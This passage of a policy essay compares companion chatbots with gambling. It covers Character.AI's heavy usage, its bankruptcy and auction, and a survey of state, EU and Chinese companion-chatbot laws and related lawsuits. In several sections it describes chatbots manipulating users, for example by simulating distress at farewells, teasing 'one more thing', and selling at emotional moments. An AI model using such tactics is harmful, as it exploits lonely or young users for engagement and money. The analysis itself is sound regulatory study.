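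A small group of users also accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations with ChatGPT, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, which included an analysis of more than three million conversations. In 2025, Yutong Zhang and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI for *The Rise of AI Companions: How Human-Chatbot Relationships Influence Well-Being*. People with fewer close relationships were more likely to use the app for companionship, and people who used it intensively for that purpose reported lower well-being. As with heavy gambling and debt, either could be causing the other.

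Character.AI's usage looks different from a general assistant's. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, told the bankruptcy court in October 2026 that the app had about 12 million monthly users and that active users averaged about 120 minutes a day (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*). An average that high makes it unlikely that the typical active user visits only briefly, because if nine in ten spent 20 minutes a day on the app, the remaining tenth would have to average 17 hours.

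The figure needs some caution because Adams was trying to sell the company, and the declaration doesn't explain how time was measured or whether an app left open counts. The average may also date from before the company stopped open-ended chat for under-18s. Still, it supports the early reports of two hours a day and suggests that heavy use is ordinary on this app.

### Two hours a day, and still bankrupt

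Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, even though its customers spent two hours a day on the app. If chatbots worked like slot machines, that much use would have made the company very rich. The app took in $5.3 million in August 2026, its best month, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising, but it was still losing $8–9 million a month.

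Computing was the largest known cost. The company spent $13.8 million a month on it in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays 404 Media's reporting on the declaration. It spent $56.1 million in the first eight months of 2026, about $7 million a month, after moving to cheaper chips and adapting openly available models instead of building its own. Staff cost about another $2.5 million a month.

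These figures allow a rough comparison with a slot machine. If a quarter of the 12 million monthly users opened the app on a given day and stayed for two hours, users would have spent about 186 million hours on it in August. The company would then have earned around 3 cents per hour of use and spent nearly 4 cents on computing. The slot machine player in the first section, betting $1 a spin, lost $48 an hour, more than a thousand times what the company earned. The number of daily users is a guess, but no plausible correction would close that gap.

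Subscriptions explain much of it. At the usual price of $9.99 a month, $2.8 million in revenue implies about 280,000 subscribers, or 2% of monthly users. The real number may be somewhat higher, since some people pay a lower annual rate. Subscription revenue is about as concentrated as revenue from loot boxes, but a subscriber who talks for eight hours a day pays the same $9.99 as one who talks for ten minutes. The flat price works as a spending cap that protects users, though nobody designed it to.

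Even with no computing costs, Character.ai would still have lost $1–2 million in August. Lawsuits over harm to young users added legal costs, but the company considered the business unsustainable even without them, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). Companions may still be able to make money despite this failure. Companion apps earned $150 million on mobile devices between January and March 2026, over 12 times what they earned in the same months of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026).

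### The auction

Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. Before the bankruptcy, its banker approached 28 potential buyers and got one offer, which was unusable (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*). The company would have shut down the app if no one had wanted to run it. At the auction in December 2026, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app, the brand and the models with a bid worth just over $32 million. Disney won a licence to some of Character.AI's technology and other intellectual property for $20 million.

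The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the winning bid at $24.7 million. That is about $2 per monthly user, and users supposedly spend two hours a day on the app. The price isn't purely a measure of the market value of heavy use, because the banker blamed the weak interest on lawsuits and regulators. But those risks arose partly from how people, some of them children, used the app. The court still had to approve both sales at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

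The buyer would also get users' chat histories, which may contain their fears, sexual interests and worst moments, whereas a casino's loyalty card records bets. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the terms and argued that the buyer should remain bound by Character.AI's original privacy promises. The company replied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it would transfer the data only so that people could keep using their accounts, and that it would not transfer the accounts of under-18s. It can reliably exclude those accounts only if it knows which users are under 18.

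### How to make each message pay

To make a profit, a new owner has to earn more from each hour of conversation or spend less on it. Several common ways of charging would do this, but would also give the company a gambling operator's interest in heavy use. The table uses invented prices and assumes each reply costs 0.2 cents to produce.

| Way of charging | Profit or loss on one more message |
|---|---|
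| Flat subscription | Loses 0.2 cents |
| Credits, at $5 for 500 messages | Earns 0.8 cents |
| Advertising, with one ad every ten messages at $5 per 1,000 views | Loses 0.15 cents |
| The same advertising, once a reply costs only 0.02 cents | Earns 0.03 cents |

Message credits are most like a slot machine, since the user pays for every message. A user who runs out has to stop and decide whether to buy more, but an automatic top-up removes that pause, and a price in "gems" hides the cost, as it does in many games. At the rate in the table, a lonely person who writes 300 messages a day would pay $90 a month for credits instead of $9.99, and would become the app's equivalent of a VIP.

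Character.AI was already moving towards advertising. Its monthly ad revenue grew fivefold between July 2025 and August 2026, to $2.5 million, but that covered only about 36% of its computing bill. On those figures, an extra hour of conversation lost money, unless much of the bill was for training or idle machines. The same ad revenue would cover the bill if computing became about two-thirds cheaper. The company had already halved its bill in two years, so extra messages may soon make money, as extra spins on a slot machine do.

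Random paid items don't depend on the cost of a message. Talkie, one of the apps that De Freitas and colleagues audited, lets users draw collectible character cards at random. A companion could sell a mystery outfit or a surprise photograph in the same way. The user's attachment would make the draw more appealing, and the rules for loot boxes would apply largely unchanged.

The most worrying method is to sell at emotional moments. Replika has sent free users blurred romantic images that they must subscribe to see. A bot could also wait until the user says goodbye, mention that it has one more thing to say, and charge a dollar to reveal it. Harrah's had to estimate a gambler's pain point from betting records and send an employee across the floor, whereas a companion can recognise distress in the user's own words and make an offer in its next reply. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*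 (Figueroa, 2026) cites the case of a man who spent $10,000 on in-app purchases for a virtual girlfriend. This is a single anecdote, but a user paying a flat $9.99 a month would take more than 80 years to spend as much.

Figueroa argues for a ban on undisclosed promotion inside companion conversations, because a user who believes a friend is talking doesn't expect a sales pitch. The harm from one such message may look trivial, but it adds up across millions of conversations. But a ban on hidden promotion would still let a bot plead openly for a purchase. A stricter rule would ban all selling in the conversation, require prices in ordinary money on a separate page, and cap each account's monthly spending, which would leave companies much less to gain from a user in distress.

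## The companion chatbot laws and what they take from the older rules

A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026 will require companies to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from asking children for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". This restriction does not cover adults. Twelve American states had passed companion chatbot laws by that month, and New York added a second, much stricter law in October. Many clauses in these laws resemble older rules on gambling and games, but lawmakers have not always copied the rules that worked.

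### Rewards "at unpredictable intervals"

The clause closest to gambling research began in California's first companion chatbot bill, SB 243. CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) reproduces the bill's successive versions. The earliest version would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions, and a later one extended this to users of all ages. An analysis for the California Legislature described the clause as a rule against a "variable reinforcement schedule", a term from Skinner's pigeon experiments.

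The same clause covered anything that encouraged "increased engagement, usage, or response rates", so it could have applied to almost any improvement in a chatbot. TechNet and other trade groups opposed the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators removed the clause and a requirement for regular independent audits in the last amendment before the bill passed, so neither is in the signed law (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025).

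ITIF attributed the phrase quoted in the first section to New York's A6767, but that bill as introduced contains no such clause, and the words match California's bill instead. A6767, the New York State Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025), would have required a protocol for users who mention harming themselves or others, and a repeated notice that the companion is a computer program.

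The idea survived elsewhere. *Chatbot Laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists Colorado, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska as states that ban variable rewards for minors. The *Conversational AI Services Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has nearly the same wording. *AI Chatbot Companions*, from the Center for Industry Self-Regulation, also names Oregon and Georgia, but for the broader category of rewards and affirmation designed to maximise engagement.

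The surviving version, in Idaho's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026), bars a company from giving a user "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" only if the company knows or is reasonably certain that the user is a minor and intends to increase engagement. Iowa's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services* has almost the same rule. Both states left out California's phrase about an inconsistent number of actions, which is what defines a slot machine's reward schedule.

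This wording would change little in a typical companion. Critics who compare chatbots with slot machines are thinking of the warm replies, which are not points or badges. Replika awards points for every message, which is predictable and therefore allowed. Talkie's random character cards are a harder case. The company could argue that the interval is predictable because a user who asks for a card always gets one. A state could answer that the real reward is the rare cards, which arrive as unpredictably as a slot machine's wins. The state would still have to prove intent, probably from internal documents like the ones that exposed Nexon.

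ITIF opposes most of the stricter proposals but considers rules on reward systems reasonable, which is unsurprising because they cost companies so little. California lost less than it might seem when it dropped its clause on reward systems, since the evidence for restricting flattery and simulated affection is stronger than the evidence for restricting rewards.

### The twelve state laws

All 12 laws require AI notices and crisis protocols, and most restrict what a chatbot may do with minors. Only the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by September 2026, according to Tobey and colleagues. The other nine take effect in 2027.

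Connecticut, Georgia, New York, Oregon and Washington list forbidden tactics in detail. Eichen and Leong report that most of these states ban simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment when a minor tries to end a conversation or delete an account. The bans match the research fairly closely, since De Freitas and colleagues found that needy farewells delay people from leaving. However, the most effective farewell in those experiments was the promise of "one more thing", which expresses no distress, so a ban on simulated distress would probably not cover it. The participants were also adults, and these clauses protect only minors.

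Most states judge a company by whether it took reasonable measures to prevent harmful behaviour, but Connecticut forbids a company to offer a companion to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A persistent user can get almost any language model to produce almost any sentence, so a strict court could treat this as a ban on companions for minors, though a lenient one could ask whether the interaction was likely in ordinary use. The rule still gives companies a reason to look for problems before release, because a company that didn't test its bot can't easily claim that nobody could have foreseen what it would do.

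Colorado requires companies to use commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods to learn or estimate users' ages. It also lets minors decide whether a chatbot remembers them. On 11 August 2026, the state's attorney general published proposed rules, which Tobey and colleagues think may shape enforcement.

The penalties differ far more than the duties. Colorado can seek $5,000 for each violation and counts every unlawful output separately, so 100 unlawful replies could cost a company $500,000. Iowa caps an operator's civil penalties at $500,000, however many children are affected, although a court can award actual damages instead if they are higher. That cap equals about three days of Character.AI's revenue, which was $5.3 million in August 2026. Users can sue under the chatbot laws of California, Oregon and Washington, but not under those of Colorado or Iowa.

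### California's daily limit and audits

The September law, SB 1119, also known as Adam's Law, goes well beyond SB 243. Its main duties begin in July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), children's accounts must start with these settings:

- Memory of earlier conversations is off.
- Push notifications are off.
- A single session can last at most one hour.
- Total time on the company's companion chatbots is at most two hours a day.

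Only a parent whose account is linked to the child's can change the settings. This rule is close to the lesson of Victoria's YourPlay cards, which hardly anyone used when they were optional. It also comes closer than anything else in these laws to a hard limit on a gambling machine, and it directly restricts hours of use.

These limits restrict use less than they appear to. The law sets no minimum break between sessions, so an app might let a child start a second hour almost immediately, much as Florida's payday borrowers could take out a new loan after a day. The daily limit applies to each company's chatbots separately, so a child who reaches it can open another company's app. That limit is two hours, about what Character.AI's active users reportedly averaged, so it would barely restrict a child who uses the app that much.

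SB 1119 also requires companies to take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behaviour toward children, including romantic interest, excessive flattery, claims to have emotions, and discouraging breaks. Discouraging breaks might include saying "one more thing". The list does not include unpredictable rewards.

The law copies more from slot machine testing than any other American chatbot statute described here. Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion, a company must assess its risks to children and document what it did about them. If the company relies only on public benchmarks, it has to explain why. Independent auditors must check the company every two years, starting by January 2029, and before any major change that the company itself has assessed as increasing the risk. As in Nevada, the company pays for the inspection and the inspector may have no financial interest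 in it. But a Californian auditor reports on policies and controls rather than approving the product, and the full report stays confidential.

Until 2032, the audit requirement exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Character.AI would earn about $64 million a year if every month matched its best. All companion apps together earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, so perhaps no specialist company will reach the threshold. California's audits will therefore cover the largest general assistants and leave out apps built specifically for relationships. The companies behind those apps must still assess their risks and follow the rules on default settings.

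Earlier, stronger versions of the bill would have imposed a general duty to ensure that a companion posed no "unreasonable risk" of certain harms to a minor, and would have let injured children seek punitive damages (CalMatters, 2026). Neither provision was in the bill that passed. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had called the bill's obligations too prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network said it placed disproportionate costs on startups, according to another analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

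SB 1119 may also leave children in California with fewer protections in the first half of 2027 than they had in 2026. It deletes SB 243's protections for known minors, including the break reminder, and the replacement protections begin on 1 July. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so the old protections would end six months before the new ones begin, unless another provision covers the interval.

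### New York's restricted features

New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), known as S9051B, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lists 12 "unsafe" features. Banning some of them, such as promoting suicide or producing sexual material, is uncontroversial, but others are central to what a companion does. A chatbot may not tell a minor that it has emotions or imply a personal relationship. It may not flatter, offer "personal opinions", or bring up the minor's feelings unprompted. It also may not use personal information that the minor gave it more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session.

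The law applies to nearly any generative chatbot, whether or not its maker sells it as a companion, so it covers the general-purpose assistants that many people use for companionship.

The law defines a "covered minor" as someone whom the company actually knows to be under 18, but a company can't avoid the restrictions by never asking users their age. It may offer the restricted features only if the user is not a covered minor and it has also used an approved method to check. Everyone therefore gets the children's version until the company has evidence that they are adults, and a ticked box doesn't count as evidence. British game companies, by contrast, accepted whatever age a player entered. The law also means that adults must go through an age check before a chatbot can offer them an opinion, although companies must provide a method that is anonymous or needs no government ID.

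The first draft, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would have barred chatbots from referring to themselves as "I" or "me". It would also have let injured users sue, and told courts to presume that a chatbot contributed to an injury if it had encouraged the user's self-harm. Legislators dropped all three provisions but broadened the restriction on flattery. The final law restricts flattery of any kind, while the draft restricted it only when it took priority over a user's safety.

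The law's strictness could be a problem. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, asks whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" counts as encouragement or illegal flattery. The forum also notes that the law applies "at any point" in an interaction, so one unexpected reply might be enough to violate it. Each violation can cost up to $25,000. If a chatbot broke a rule in 1% of a million conversations with minors, the penalties could in theory reach $250 million. The attorney general would be unlikely to seek that much, but a company deciding whether to serve teenagers at all can't rely on leniency.

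Supporters can reasonably reply that much of what New York asks for is possible, since the benchmark results described earlier show that some models already refuse to act as a user's friend far more consistently than others. A company could also more easily claim to have met a vaguer duty.

### Europe's KIDS Act and the problem of memory

On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that Article 14 covers both companion and general chatbots that minors can use. Companies would have to avoid designs that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They also could not automatically switch on a chatbot or display it prominently inside a social network, video platform or game. These limits would restore some friction at the start of a conversation.

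The phrase about dependency covers the right harm, but a company would struggle to know whether it had complied. Kirk and colleagues estimated one additional person with signs of dependency for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model, and a regulator could decide either way on whether that rate makes dependency "likely". Roeingh notes that attachment can also come from how a model is trained, which Article 14 does not expressly address.

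Article 14 also bars a chatbot from using a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where safety requires it. For example, a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening may need the chatbot to take them into account the next day. The laws differ in how they handle this conflict between limiting a chatbot's memory and keeping a child safe.

| | Chatbots covered | Memory of a minor's earlier chats | Users whose age the company doesn't know |
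|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1119 | Those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Off unless a parent turns it on, with an exception for safety | Company must determine age or apply children's protections to everyone |
| New York, S9051B | Nearly all conversational AI | No use of personal information after 12 hours or in a new session | Company must treat them as minors |
| Iowa | Services meant mainly to simulate conversation | No rule | Most minors' protections don't apply |
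| EU KIDS Act proposal | Companions and general chatbots | Off by default, with an exception for safety | Duties apply if minors can use the product |

New York's rule has no safety exception. In another of the forum's examples, a child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a sweet that contains peanuts. Under New York's rule, the chatbot may be unable to use the earlier message to warn the child. California and the Commission would permit the warning.

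The evidence for restricting memory is weaker than the three texts suggest. Memory made little difference in Kirk's trial, though a child might respond differently over a year than adults did over a month. Memory also creates a privacy risk, which may be a better reason to restrict it.

The Commission followed in November with a proposed Digital Fairness Act, which would bring loot boxes, virtual currencies and addictive features into one consumer law. A rule on the payment method would apply to a chatbot that sells random photographs, or messages paid for in "gems", whether or not it counts as a companion. It would do less about an app that charges a flat subscription and keeps customers through affection.

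China's draft measures of December 2025 would regulate product design as well as notices. Companies could not design products with the goal of replacing human contact or creating dependence. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services, and a person would have to take over a conversation when a user explicitly threatened suicide. The draft would also require a security assessment of services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A human takeover is a far stronger safeguard than a helpline number, though it would be expensive for a company that already loses money on each conversation.

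### How a company could avoid the definitions

The narrowest American definitions leave an obvious loophole. Laws in Georgia, Hawaii, Oregon and Rhode Island, as well as New York's first law, cover only chatbots designed to simulate a sustained relationship. Eichen and Leong explain that a chatbot meets this definition only if it remembers earlier interactions, asks unsolicited questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. A company could remove the unsolicited questions and keep everything else, as Ohio's payday lenders kept their loans but changed their licences. Users would benefit a little from the removal of one manipulative feature, but the company would escape every other duty in the law.

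Exemptions for features of other products need equally careful drafting. Iowa excludes a feature within another app "that does not have the primary purpose of simulating human conversation". It is unclear whether "that" refers to the feature or the app. If it refers to the app, a social network could add a full companion chatbot and stay outside the law. Snapchat already includes a chatbot, My AI, in its larger product.

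California's exemption for games shows how to close that gap. A game character is exempt only if its replies stay on the subject of the game and it can't discuss topics such as mental health or sexually explicit conduct. New York likewise exempts customer service and research bots only if they can't talk about anything else. Georgia and Washington exempt customer service bots unless they sustain a relationship or draw emotional responses from users.

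Idaho's law contains another possible loophole. It exempts services open only to people with "a commercial agreement, enterprise contract, or similar business arrangement" with the company. Legislators presumably had workplace software in mind, but read literally, the exemption also covers a companion open only to subscribers who pay $9.99 a month, because they have a commercial agreement with its maker. A court would probably reject that reading, but clearer wording would have avoided the question.

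Rules that depend on what a company knows also give it a reason not to find out. SB 243 protects only users whom the company "knows" to be minors. Connecticut, Georgia and Oregon use a broader test that also covers users the company had reason to know were minors. Age signals from phones will make ignorance harder to claim, since a company that receives one will have actual knowledge of the user's age.

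Exemptions for small firms are a weaker form of the same problem. The KIDS Act would excuse micro and small enterprises from monitoring their chatbots after release. EU law generally treats a company as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. A few programmers using a rented model could stay below those limits while running a companion with a huge user base. The number of users would be a better threshold, and China's draft uses that approach.

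### Lawsuits under older laws

Most of the new laws have not taken effect, so people who allege harm have relied on older ones. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user of Character.AI, died by suicide. Garcia relied mainly on product liability, which makes a seller responsible for harm caused by a defective design. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

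The companies settled several such cases in January 2026, according to AlgeriaTech, so no jury decided whether the app's design had caused a death. The judge's early ruling doesn't bind other courts. Adam Raine also died by suicide, and his parents have sued OpenAI with similar allegations about ChatGPT.

Product liability has advantages over a list of banned features. It can cover harmful designs that no legislator thought of, and it gives lawyers access to company documents. Companies also gain less by reclassifying their products, because a court asks whether the product was defective and doesn't need to decide whether it was a "companion". But a claim comes after the injury, and a family must prove that the chatbot caused it. Suicide usually has several causes, which is why New York's abandoned presumption would have mattered so much. Product liability also offers little to someone who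 loses sleep and friends over two years without an injury that a court would recognise. And compensation depends on the company having money. Wonga's customers recovered very little after it collapsed, and Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

States can also sue under older, general consumer protection laws. Eight of them sued OpenAI this way in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes an activist who called it the most significant coordinated state action yet against an AI company. Like the American case against the publisher of Genshin Impact, the lawsuit doesn't depend on a special definition of the product.

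### General duties and specific bans

A duty of care would require a company to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. A duty of loyalty, which North Carolina's bill SB 624 proposed, would require it to put the user's interests ahead of its own. ITIF objects that such duties are vague and that companies would therefore protect themselves by making companions harder to use for minors, or even for everybody.

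That is a fair prediction, and Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for teenagers shows that companies will withdraw a service under legal pressure. Specific lists also have a weakness. If simulated distress is banned, a company can replace the plea with a cliffhanger and stay within the law. Britain's gambling regulator could stop this kind of evasion by Betfred and Paddy Power because it controlled their licences. No American state described here licenses companion companies, so the courts would have to enforce a broad duty. The best arrangement may be a short list of clear bans, which tells companies what they must do, and a general duty that covers tactics the list omits. California had both in its draft but kept only the list.

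Family law suggests another way to think about the duty. Courts intervene in marriages over abuse, exploitation and the terms of separation, and they protect children more than adults. They don't ban marriages because some are harmful, or try to measure how attached a spouse should be. A similar approach to companion chatbots would favour rules on threats, money and leaving over rules on how warm a chatbot can be. It would support letting users leave easily and keep a copy of their conversations, and making companies give notice before they withdraw a model. The analogy is limited because a court must weigh the interests of both spouses, whereas a chatbot company's interest is commercial, so the law can favour the user much more strongly.

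ITIF also opposes banning minors from using companion chatbots, as Minnesota's SF 1857 would. It argues that some young people would lose a private place to practise conversation or get help with schoolwork, while others would get around the ban with a VPN or a parent's details. Belgium's experience with loot boxes supports the point about evasion. The benefits are harder to assess, because the long trials of companions found little lasting relief from loneliness and mostly studied adults.

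### The free-speech objection

American chatbot companies can argue that their product consists of words, a defence that bookmakers and payday lenders could rarely use. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, says the vague wording of New York's legislation raises First Amendment concerns and could restrict tutoring and homework tools. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* raised constitutional objections to the earlier version and argued that it imposed strict liability even where nobody had been deceived.

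The precedents support different conclusions. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, because games are protected speech and children have a right to receive it. In 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages, but that ruling concerned material that states may keep from children, which does not include friendly conversation. In the Garcia case, the judge said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat Character.AI's output as speech. The case settled before a higher court could decide the question.

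The closest ruling on addictive design came from a federal appeals court in September 2025, in a challenge to California's limits on personalised social media feeds for minors. The court largely refused to block the law, because whether a feed expresses a company's views depends on how its algorithm works. It did block a rule requiring platforms to hide like counts by default, because that rule singled out particular content.

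On that reasoning, the safest clauses are those that apply whatever the chatbot says, such as California's daily limit and its default on notifications. Clauses about emotions, opinions and flattery are more open to challenge, because an official has to read a reply to know whether it is legal. A state could defend a ban on claims to be human as a rule against deception, but it would have much more trouble defending a ban on telling a 17-year-old which of two novels is better. Under New York's law, if a court strikes down one clause, the rest stays in force, so the state could lose its rule on opinions and keep its rule on memory.
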